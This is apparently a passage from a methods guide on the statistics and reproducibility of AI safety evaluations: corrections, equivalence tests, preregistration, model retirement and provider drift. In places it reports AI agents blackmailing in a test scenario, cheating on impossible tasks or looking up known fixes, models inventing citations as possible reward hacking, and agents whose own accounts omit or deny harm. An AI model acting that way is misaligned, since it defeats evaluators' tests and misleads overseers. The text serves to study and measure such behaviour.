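Holm limits the chance of even one false positive in the whole list, so it suits a confirmatory claim, such as that mitigation A works and a company should deploy it. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It suits an exploratory search for models that deserve a closer look, where a few false leads do little harm. In the experiment on scaffolds and safety described earlier, Gringras used Holm for the three main comparisons and Benjamini-Hochberg to mark notable results for single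 models.

Corrections increase the number of trials an experiment needs. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% with 80% power takes 354 trials per condition at the usual threshold of 0.05, but about 670 at a threshold of 0.0025. If the team makes only two confirmatory claims, one about each mitigation's average effect over the 10 models, the strictest threshold is 0.025 and each condition needs about 430 trials. The team can still publish all 20 separate effects as exploratory results. The largest of 20 estimates also tends to be too large. Neither correction fixes this, but partial pooling addresses it.

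### Showing that two conditions are equivalent

A non-significant result doesn't show that a mitigation has no effect. In the file layout experiment from *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, agents had to add a comment to each function they wrote. They complied for 67.7% of functions when the instruction was at the top of the file and 61.8% when it was at the bottom. The P value was 0.055 before correction and 0.554 after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for ten comparisons of positions.

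The position of the instruction could matter quite a lot. The estimated effect is a fall of 5.9 points, and the interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to roughly zero. The study says its data rule out position effects above about 6 points, but 6 points is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval.

The study has better evidence that the file's length and a contradictory instruction in another file made no difference. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under another, was about 10 in favor of no effect for length and about 19 for the contradictory instruction. These ratios depend on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis predicts, so the study checked them under several assumptions.

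An equivalence test is more direct. The team first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true difference of −Δ or lower and the other to rule out +Δ or higher. If both reject at the 5% level, the team can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. In practice, the team can check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons because both have to reject.

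The burden of proof is the reverse of the usual one. A small experiment often finds no significant difference, but it can't show equivalence because its interval is too wide. If two conditions have the same true rate *p*, the number of independent trials per condition for 80% power is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/Δ²

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% threshold. The 1.28 allows a 10% chance of failure at each end of the margin, or 20% in total. For rates near 50%, *n* is about 42,800 trials per condition for a margin of 1 point, 10,700 for 2 points and 1,700 for 5 points. If the true difference is 1 point instead of zero, showing that it is within 2 points takes about 30,900 trials per condition.

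Showing equivalence is one sound reason to run a very large study. A company might want to know that mitigation A doesn't reduce the amount of useful work an agent completes, or that a cheap mitigation is as safe as an expensive one. With 20,000 trials per condition, the invented experiment could show equivalence within 2 points for the average over its own models and scenarios. It couldn't do so for a single model with a rate near 50%, because the 90% interval for the difference would extend 2.6 points to either side, assuming the 2,000 trials in each cell are independent. Even an observed difference of zero would not show equivalence within 2 points.

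A study needs many scenarios as well as many trials to support general claims about similar scenarios. If the difference between two conditions varies by 8 points from one scenario to another, showing equivalence within 2 points takes at least 137 scenarios, no matter how many times the team repeats each one.

The margin also has to suit the baseline. If an agent does harm in 2% of trials, a doubling of harm would count as unimportant under a margin of 2 points. A margin of 0.2 points would be more sensible, but it would require about 84,000 trials per condition.

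### Significantly different and equivalent

Gringras's experiment, on six models from February 2026, compared direct questions with three scaffolds: the critic and map-reduce, described earlier, and ReAct, which lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. Besides social bias, common misconceptions and flattery, the benchmarks tested whether models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each set-up produced about 15,000 of the 60,112 answers:

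| Set-up | Safe answers | Change in points (95% interval) | P value (Holm) | Equivalent within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 0.017 | Yes |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | 0.017 | Yes |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | below 0.001 | No |

ReAct and the critic were both statistically significantly less safe than direct questions, but the differences were small enough for them to count as equivalent. The finding of significance was less stable than the finding of equivalence. Claude Opus 4.6 had helped to build the test software, so Gringras repeated the analysis without that model. The falls in safety shrank only slightly, to 0.5 and 0.75 points, but neither was still significant.

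The finding of equivalence depends on the margin. The 90% intervals reached −1.2 points for ReAct and −1.4 for the critic, so neither scaffold would have passed with a margin of 1 point. A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can almost always find one that gives the answer they want. Gringras chose 2 points before collecting the data, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

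A scaffold can also be equivalent to direct questions on average and still change results on individual benchmarks. The critic's harm on the bias questions and its benefit on the misconception questions, reported earlier, largely cancelled out. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark were equivalent to direct questions.

Effects on different models also cancelled out. On the flattery questions, map-reduce raised the average score of the five models tested by 0.4 points, which was not significant. But Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points (from 49.0% to 32.2%) and Llama 4's rose by 18.8 (from 11.0% to 29.8%). Chance is a very unlikely explanation for these two changes, even if they are the most extreme of many results. A Bonferroni correction for the 69 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold would require an effect of about 3.4 standard errors. With roughly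 500 answers per combination, the two effects are about 5.5 and 7.6 standard errors from zero.

Gringras restored the multiple-choice options on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions to test how much of map-reduce's effect came from removing them. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, between 40% and 66% for three other models, and none for Llama 4.

The experiment tested scaffolds on conventional benchmarks, not mitigations in rich simulations. Its methods would suit comparing mitigations in such simulations, but its figures don't predict a mitigation's effect in them.

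### Choices that nobody counts

Corrections for multiple testing cover only the tests the researcher reports. Suppose a team could treat failed trials in three ways, use either of two judges, and include or exclude the models that never do harm. That gives 12 possible analyses of one mitigation. If the team tries them all and publishes the most favourable, the chance of a false positive is 5% if all 12 always agree and about 46% if they are independent. Readers see only one P value and cannot tell that it needs a correction.

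The choice of scoring method alone can produce a finding. In an earlier version of the scaffold study, a program identified refusals by keyword. Gringras later rescored the answers with a model judge, and four of the five exploratory findings changed. DeepSeek V3.2's handling of borderline requests had softened by 14.2 points under keyword scoring, but moved 3.6 points in the opposite direction under the judge. With rescoring, the share of intermediate calls that seemed to leak information dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%. One finding barely changed: map-reduce reduced needless refusals by 13.7 points under the judge and 15.3 under keyword scoring.

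The format of the questions can change which model looks best. On 70 flattery questions, GPT-5.2 scored highest with multiple-choice options (57.1%, against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6). When the models wrote their own answers, Claude scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the written ones, so the difference in scoring may explain some of the change.

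Gringras estimated the reliability of the combined safety score at 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, but this estimate also depends on such choices. It rose to 0.58 without the flattery benchmark, fell to 0 with the data from before the exclusions, and was 0.37 with a method that could include all six models. Every interval started at 0 and extended to at least 0.75. The intervals are too wide to tell whether the combined score is useless or very good, so it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

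### Specification curves

A specification curve shows whether a conclusion depends on one particular analysis. The researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice in the analysis, runs every combination and plots the estimates in order of size.

Gringras's main curve covers 18 analyses, one for each combination of three choices. An analysis could include all four benchmarks, leave out flattery or leave out refusals. It could include all six models, leave out Claude Opus 4.6 or leave out DeepSeek V3.2. It could count unreadable answers as unsafe or exclude them. Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 analyses, with odds ratios between 0.51 and 0.73. The critic's effect was significant in 15 and ReAct's in 12.

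A wider, exploratory curve varied nine choices in 384 analyses. Map-reduce appeared in 256 of them and lowered the odds of a safe answer in 249, significantly in 233. The critic slightly lowered safety in the main analysis but significantly raised it in 74.2% of the analyses in the wider curve. The claim that map-reduce lowers scores on these benchmarks is therefore robust, but the direction of the critic's average effect depends on the choice of analysis.

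The 18 analyses use much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 18 independent confirmations would be. A curve also covers only the choices someone thought to vary. Gringras had listed 29 choices, and the two curves covered only some of them.

Specification curves can also miss plain errors. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, the scoring program sometimes counted the word "I" at the start of a sentence as an answer labelled I. Correcting this error reduced the gap between two products from 48 points to 15. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers next to their scores, not from the specification curve.

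### Writing the plan first

Preregistration limits these choices. Before collecting data, researchers publicly archive a dated plan that states their hypotheses, main outcome, exclusions and statistical tests. They can still depart from the plan, but readers can see where they did.

In the scaffold study, Gringras's dated plan specified a model judge, so the earlier use of keywords was a visible departure rather than one reasonable option among several. Gringras also predicted the results for each benchmark in the plan, and most of those predictions were wrong. He correctly predicted that the critic would reduce flattery, although the improvement was only 2.1 points. He also predicted that scaffolds would make no difference on the misconception questions, but map-reduce lowered the score by 19.3 points. Without a dated plan, a researcher could claim to have expected that result.

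A registered plan can still have flaws. The questions that Gringras first registered as a test of flattery actually asked for facts about AI systems. Gringras replaced them in an addendum to the plan and kept the original questions as a control task unrelated to safety. Other parts of the plan were too ambitious. For example, it called for a specification curve of 1,000 to 2,000 analyses, several times as many as the study ran.

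Preregistration can also delay publication, and AI models can be out of date within months. A team that has never run its scenarios may not know which tools will break or what kinds of harm will occur, so it may have to amend a detailed plan repeatedly. These are good reasons to keep the plan short, but weaker reasons to have no plan. Choosing the main outcome, the judge and the rule for failed trials takes little time compared with building 20 scenarios, and the team has to make these choices anyway.

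A strict plan could also discourage researchers from following up surprises. The largest effect in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* was one that nobody had planned to test. With each additional function an agent wrote in a session, the odds that it followed the instruction fell by about 5.6%. The P value was around 10⁻⁴⁹, far too small to be the result of trying many analyses. However, the decline was not steady, and one of the three tasks with enough functions to test showed no average decline, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to other tasks. The paper reports the effect as a discovery made during the analysis that needs independent replication.

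### A fixed plan with labelled exploration

The sensible compromise is to fix a few confirmatory tests in advance, explore the data freely, and label those further findings as exploratory. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used this approach to study whether models invent references because their training rewards answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi fixed 900 questions and registered the plan before collecting any answers, then tested 12 versions of open models at different stages of training, each with four prompts. Each of the two main experiments had five confirmatory tests, with a Holm correction across the five.

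One prediction held up very well. When the prompt asked for citations, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 34% to 74% in models that had gone through post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In models without post-training, it fell from 9% to 1%. The data did not support another prediction, that post-training would increase invention most for questions about real but obscure works (the odds ratio was 1.09 per stage of training, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.21). Naboulsi reports this as a null result.

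The plan has 14 dated amendments. For each one, Naboulsi lists the evidence available at the time, so readers can judge whether the results could have influenced the change.

One amendment concerned a control prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning citations. Longer answers have more room for invented references, so length alone might explain the effect. A pilot with a different model suggested that asking for length increased invention more than asking for citations did, and the original plan had no rule for interpreting that result. Under the amendment's first draft, every possible result would have been compatible with the hypothesis. Two rounds of critical review caught this. Under the final rule, if asking for citations led to at least 5 points less invention than asking for length, the result would count against the claim that asking for citations was the cause.

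The amendment also had to specify how to calculate the difference, because a registered rule is useful only if some result could count against the hypothesis. Two reasonable calculations on the pilot data gave −2 and −7 points, on opposite sides of the threshold. In the main experiment, asking for citations led to 28.4 points more invention than asking for length, which was far from the threshold.

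Another amendment disclosed a more serious problem. The plan had calculated power for 23 models, but the study ran only 12. Naboulsi noticed this after the prediction about obscure works had failed. The power of that test had dropped from 97.5% to 73%, and to 54% at the strictest Holm threshold, so the null result was much weaker evidence against the prediction than it would have been with 23 models.

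Naboulsi then added three of the missing models. Collecting more data after a disappointing result carries the same risk as repeatedly checking for significance, so Naboulsi first fixed which models to add and committed to reporting the outcome either way. With 15 models, the power was 83% at the ordinary threshold. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01, which is compatible with at most a very small increase of the kind predicted. This is much stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the first null result.

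Naboulsi's plan called for confidence intervals based on refitting the statistical model to 10,000 simulated datasets. This would have taken about 19,200 hours of computing, summed across parallel processes, so Naboulsi used ordinary intervals instead. Trying the planned analysis on artificial data before registering it would reveal such problems early.

An exploratory check led the study to make one of its claims more modest. A simple scoring program that looked only at surface features, such as the number of citations, scored answers from post-trained models higher in 86% of pairs. In the planned control, which compared answers whose citation counts differed by at most one, that figure fell only to 79%. Naboulsi realised that this still allowed comparisons between one citation and none, and added a check with exactly equal counts, where the figure fell to 52%. The higher scores had come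 from the number of citations rather than from how convincing they were. The study labels the equal-count check as added after seeing the data.

A one-page plan for the invented experiment could include two confirmatory tests, one of mitigation A's average effect over the 10 models and one of mitigation B's, with a Holm correction applied to the pair. It would also specify the judge, the rule for failed trials, the weight of each model, and a margin for deciding that a mitigation leaves useful work unchanged. The 20 effects on individual models would be exploratory.

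Exploratory findings are easier to follow up in simulated trials than in medicine, where a new trial can take years. If the data suggest that mitigation B fails whenever a supervisor presses the agent to hurry, the team can write new scenarios with impatient supervisors, register that one prediction and test it on fresh trials. It should run these trials while the same models are still available.

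## Reproducing a result after the models have changed

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in its model ID. Requests to it on Anthropic's own service now fail, so a team that tested a mitigation on it can't run new trials there. Other researchers may still be able to reproduce the team's result, depending on what counts as reproducing it.

### Three standards

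A recomputation repeats the analysis on the saved data. A rerun collects new trials with the same model snapshot, scenarios, scaffold and judge. A replication tests for the same effect in new models or new scenarios.

| Standard | What is new | Evidence that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Nothing | Exactly the published numbers |
| Rerun | The trials | An effect that differs from the original by no more than chance allows |
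| Replication | The models or scenarios | An effect within the range that the original experiment predicts |

Recomputing a result doesn't require access to the models, so it remains possible after they are retired. It can uncover serious errors, such as the one in Gringras's side experiment, where the scoring program sometimes mistook the word "I" for an answer. But it can't show whether the original results were due to chance.

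Reproduction also fails if the team doesn't say which trials it left out. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure problems meant that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If an agent solves 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### When two estimates agree

Suppose one team found that mitigation A lowered a model's harmful-action rate by 10 percentage points, and a second team tested the same snapshot a month later and found a reduction of 7 points. Each team ran 2,000 trials per condition on the same 20 scenarios. With the run-to-run variance of 0.15 assumed earlier, each team's estimate of the reduction has a standard error of 1.2 points.

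The two estimates differ by 3 points, with a standard error of √(1.2² + 1.2²), or 1.7 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points, so chance could explain the difference, but the mitigation could also have lost more than half of its effect. The second team would need an equivalence test to show that the effect had changed by less than 5 points, and this rerun would fail it because the 90% interval extends to almost 6 points.

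People often check instead whether the new estimate lies inside the old confidence interval. Here it lies outside the old interval of 7.6 to 12.4 points, even though the difference between the two estimates isn't significant. Even if nothing has changed, a rerun of the same size will land outside the original 95% interval about 17% of the time, because the new estimate varies too. Checking whether both results are significant is no better, because falls of 10 and 3 points would both be significant here even though they clearly differ.

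A replication has to allow for more variation. If the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points between models, two sound experiments on separate sets of 10 models could find averages 17 points apart. A result from a single new model should be compared with the prediction interval, which in the earlier example ran from a fall of 78 points to a rise of 18. Few results would fall outside an interval that wide, so a replication on one model is weak evidence either way.

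### Retired snapshots and redirected names

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews.

Several results described earlier will soon be impossible to rerun in the usual way. The *ImpossibleBench* experiment tested Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic retired in August 2026, and GPT-5 and o3, which OpenAI will shut down on 11 December. The larger blackmail experiment used GPT-4.1 as one of its agents and GPT-4o as the judge, and OpenAI will shut down both on 14 January 2027.

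Researchers can sometimes still use a model after its developer retires it. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes them away from researchers who want to compare them. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again.

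Providers also remove settings and tools. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API (the interface through which programs use a model), so an old script that sets the temperature now gets an error with that version. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation product and stored prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. A team should therefore keep its own copies of everything it needs to rerun its trials.

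A model's name may also stop referring to the same model. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company changed the model behind the name chat-latest at least four times between June and November 2026. Even a dated name can return a different model. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes requesting gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 and receiving a response labelled gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06. The label revealed the switch, so a team should save the model name returned with each response as well as the one it requested.

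A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If a team whose agents read screenshots had run its control trials on 24 September and its mitigation trials on 26 September, it could have mistaken the effect of the fix for an effect of the mitigation.

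### Server faults

Providers sometimes change a model's behaviour by accident and don't notice for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. On Amazon's service, the bug misrouted at most 0.18% of requests.

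Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The fault could still have distorted a comparison of mitigations. If it raised the harm rate by 20 points in 16% of trials, a cell run entirely in the worst hour would show a rate 3.2 points too high, which is more than the 2.4-point margin of error for one model's effect in the invented experiment.

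Researchers can compare the times of their trials with a provider's incident log, but they may have to check again later. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported on 12 September that the company had identified the causes of the quality problems, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

### One open-weight model on different hosts

Anyone can save a copy of an open-weight model, so a provider can't fully withdraw it. But the results also depend on the inference engine, the software that loads the weights and generates the text. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested five models on six engines with the same prompts, chip and greedy decoding. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B solved between 61.9% and 78.5% of a set of school maths problems, depending on the engine. One engine, Ollama, caused most of that gap, and the other five gave results within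 5 points of each other. For Qwen3 30B, the results from all six engines were within 0.1 points of each other.

The engine also affected safety, as the same DeepSeek model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 points between engines. If a team changed engines between its control and mitigation trials, a useless mitigation could therefore appear to have a large effect. Pape and colleagues analysed 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely named the engine, so readers usually can't check for this.

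Default settings also make results harder to reproduce. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, compared three very small models in five software frameworks. With each framework's default settings, the choice of framework accounted for about 39% of the variability in scores, and random sampling and differences in the defaults accounted for the rest. They recommend publishing the software's name and version along with all the generation settings.

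Commercial hosts of the same model can differ in ways that customers can't see. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B and found that the best and worst differed by 4.8 points in overall quality and 9.5 points on a maths contest, though chance alone would produce some gap among 19 services. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may serve a quantized model, which stores its weights less precisely, without saying so. Proprietary models also usually come with default instructions, whereas the open models on the website initially had none.

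Agents also need a host that handles tool calls correctly. In a test on Moonshot AI's own service, the model Kimi K2 made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a first attempt to run Kimi K2 on the vLLM engine, in which tool calling was broken. Moonshot now tests how well other companies' hosting of its models handles tool calls, long answers and coding tasks, as Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes. A safety team should run similar tests before its trials, because broken tool calls can make an agent look safer than it is.

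### Testing whether an API has changed

Researchers can test statistically whether an API still serves the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared text sampled from 31 commercial services with text sampled from the Llama weights that Meta released. For 11 of the services, the two sets of samples came from different distributions.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much cheaper test for whether a model behind an API has changed. Every hour, a program sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. It then compares each token's average log probability between two periods. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, it shuffles the responses between the periods many times and counts how often the shuffled difference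 is at least as large. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 for the earlier method.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (particular models at particular providers) for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is 0.86 per endpoint per year. At this rate, an experiment on ten endpoints would have an 88% chance of at least one change if it lasted three months, and 15% if it lasted one week. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes, but by the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

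No provider confirmed any suspected change, and the test can't distinguish a new model from new server software. A difference may be harmless. *DiFR* (2025), an audit of companies that host Llama 3.1 8B, points out that a different chat template can look like degraded inference.

Such tests can also miss real changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a substitute model supplied about a fifth of the responses, a test like Gao's detected it hardly more often than it raised false alarms. Anthropic's routing fault affected a smaller share even in its worst hour. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the correct model.

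The newest models are harder to monitor for changes. GPT-6 Astra, for example, doesn't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It finds prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. At a temperature near 0, even a tiny change in the model alters how often each token appears. But GPT-6 Astra doesn't let users set the temperature either, so a team using it will have to rely mainly on repeating its control trials.

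### Scaffolds, tools and judges

A scaffold can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding scaffold in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the agent lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to write less. In one later evaluation, this instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April, and its API was unaffected. Counting the reversals, a team that tested Opus 4.6 through Claude Code would have seen six changes in seven weeks.

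The machine that runs the tools can also affect results. In the tests of computing resources mentioned earlier, Anthropic found that infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks with strict resource limits to 0.5% with no limits. On SWE-bench, giving agents five times as much memory raised their scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic's engineers also suspect that scores vary with the time of day, though they haven't measured this formally.

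Access to the internet can have a much larger effect. When Cursor, a company that makes coding software, blocked agents from reading a project's later history and restricted their internet access, Opus 4.8 Max's score on the coding test SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A simulated office with a live search tool could also become a different test as the web changes.

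Some providers also monitor agents on their own servers. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra's agent work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. If OpenAI stopped a trial before the agent did harm, the agent would look safer than it was. The monitoring could also make an effective mitigation look weaker than it is, because OpenAI would stop more trials without the mitigation than with it.

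The judge is usually a model too, and its developer may change or retire it. A team that has saved its transcripts can score both the old and new trials with the new judge. If the new judge marks more of the old transcripts as harmful than the old judge did, part of any apparent rise in the harm rate comes from the scoring.

### Naming the product

A test of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 led to a dispute about which version of Claude had been tested. Researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of all the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, as were about one in three of Claude's, according to a report for the US broadcaster NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

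Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because the researchers had used an API for part of the work. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar. That comparison was internal, so readers can't settle the dispute without its data.

Consumer products often include features that a developer doesn't get automatically. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can search the web and that OpenAI planned to display voting information from a partner organisation. These products also change quickly. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently updated the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its answers to requests for voting advice. A rerun on the website would therefore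 test a different product.

A team that reports only "Claude" or "ChatGPT" leaves out information that others need to interpret its results. The interface also changes the control condition in a mitigation comparison. Through an API, "no mitigation" can mean an empty system prompt, but in a consumer app it includes whatever safety instructions the company has written.

### A record of 60,000 trials

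For the invented experiment, a complete record would include the following:

| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Model | Names requested and returned, provider, and product or interface; for open weights, a checksum of the files, the numerical precision, the engine and its version, and the chip |
| Dates | Start and end time of every trial, in one time zone |
| Prompts | Full text of all system prompts, mitigations, placeholders and scenarios, and the chat template if available |
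| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, and token and step limits, including any left at their defaults |
| Scaffold and tools | Code and tool versions, processor and memory limits, and network access |
| Transcripts | Raw requests, responses and tool results, and the final state of the simulated office |
| Judge | Snapshot, instructions and settings, the verdict on every trial, and all human labels |
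| Exclusions | Every failed, repeated or omitted trial, with the cause and the rule applied |
| Analysis | Dated plan and amendments, code, software versions, random seeds, and a table with one row per trial |

The final state matters because, as explained earlier, an agent's own account can omit or deny the harm. Saving everything takes little storage. If the average transcript is 100 kilobytes, all 60,000 take up about 6 gigabytes.

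For closed models, the team will have to record some entries as "unknown", including the numerical precision and any hidden instructions. If the team publishes the whole record, developers may train later models on it, and those models might then recognise the scenarios. The team could publish half of the scenarios and share the rest only with researchers who want to rerun the experiment. If a later model behaves much better on the published half than the original models did, it may have been trained on those scenarios.

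### A rerun that separates drift from a changed effect

Before the original experiment, the team should choose an open-weight reference model, save its weights, and run it on its own machines with a fixed engine. A pilot can identify a model with an intermediate harm rate, which leaves room for the rate to rise or fall. If the reference model's results later change by more than chance would explain, the cause must be something other than the model, such as the scaffold, the tools or the judge. The team can check the engine separately by replaying saved prompts with deterministic software and comparing the tokens.

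The team should also interleave the conditions. It could divide the 100 repeats into ten blocks of 6,000 trials, each with 10 repeats of every scenario for every model and condition. The trials within a block would run in random order, and the blocks would run on different days and at different times. A server fault would then affect all three conditions about equally. If the team instead ran the control trials in one week and the mitigation trials in the next, a silent change that lowered harm by 5 points would look like a mitigation effect of 5 points.

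Finally, every rerun needs its own control trials. Suppose the team reruns the experiment after six months, with the same hosted snapshot but an updated scaffold and a new judge:

| Model | Original, no mitigation | Original, mitigation A | Rerun, no mitigation | Rerun, mitigation A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 20% | 36% | 26% |
| Hosted | 40% | 28% | 46% | 40% |

The reference model's harm rate rose by 6 points in both conditions, which is about five standard errors. Its weights have not changed, so the scaffold, tools or judge must have changed the measurement. The hosted model's control rate rose by the same amount, so there is no sign that the model itself became more dangerous.

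The mitigation effect stayed at 10 points for the reference model but fell from 12 points to 6 for the hosted one. These changes differ by 6 points, with an interval from 1 to 11. This is reasonable evidence that the mitigation now works less well on the hosted model, although the provider may have changed its servers rather than the model. If the team had reused the old control trials to save money, it would have compared 40% with 40% and concluded that the mitigation no longer worked.

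A new judge or scaffold may affect the two models differently, so the reference model is an imperfect control. Scoring the original transcripts of both models with the new judge would show how much of the difference comes from the judge. The team could also run some trials with the old scaffold, if it still works.

A rerun can be smaller than the original experiment if the team only wants to detect large changes. With 100 original repeats, the rerun needs 14 repeats of each scenario to detect a 10-point change in one model's effect with 80% power, but 89 to detect a 5-point change.

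If the provider has retired the hosted snapshot, the team has to test its successor, which makes the experiment a replication. The reference model is still useful. If its results are stable, a new scaffold or judge is less likely to explain the difference between the old and new hosted models.

### Which claims last

Absolute harm rates go out of date fastest, because they depend on almost every detail of the set-up. Switching the inference engine changed one model's vulnerability by 8.9 points, and a new model generation can change the rate completely, as it did between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 in the blackmail scenario.

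The direction of a difference seems to last longer than its size. Pape and colleagues found that their models ranked in the same order as on a reference engine in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception involved two models with very similar scores. When Anthropic repeated its test of computing resources on several Claude models, extra resources helped every time, but by different amounts. These results concern scores on ordinary tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about mitigations.

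The direct evidence is mixed. The Self-Reminder prompt helped nearly every model tested, but restricting an agent's choices helped some models and made others worse. A large average effect is more likely than a small one to keep its direction on a new model. In the earlier example, where the average fall was 30 points, the mitigation would make about one model in 15 worse. If the average fall were 10 points, with the same spread between models, it would make about three in ten worse.

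A claim about a mechanism may hold even longer, particularly if the mitigation doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. An agent can't edit a truly read-only file, whatever model it uses. But a more capable agent may find another way to cheat. In Cursor's test, Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the known fix in 63% of the tasks it solved, so making the test files read-only would not have prevented most of its cheating.

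An explanation of why a mitigation works is also easier to test on new models than an exact percentage. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 may have cheated less because calling for a human gave it an honest way to finish. If so, a new model that cheats on impossible tasks should also cheat less when it can call for a human, and a similar-looking option that doesn't end the task should help much less.
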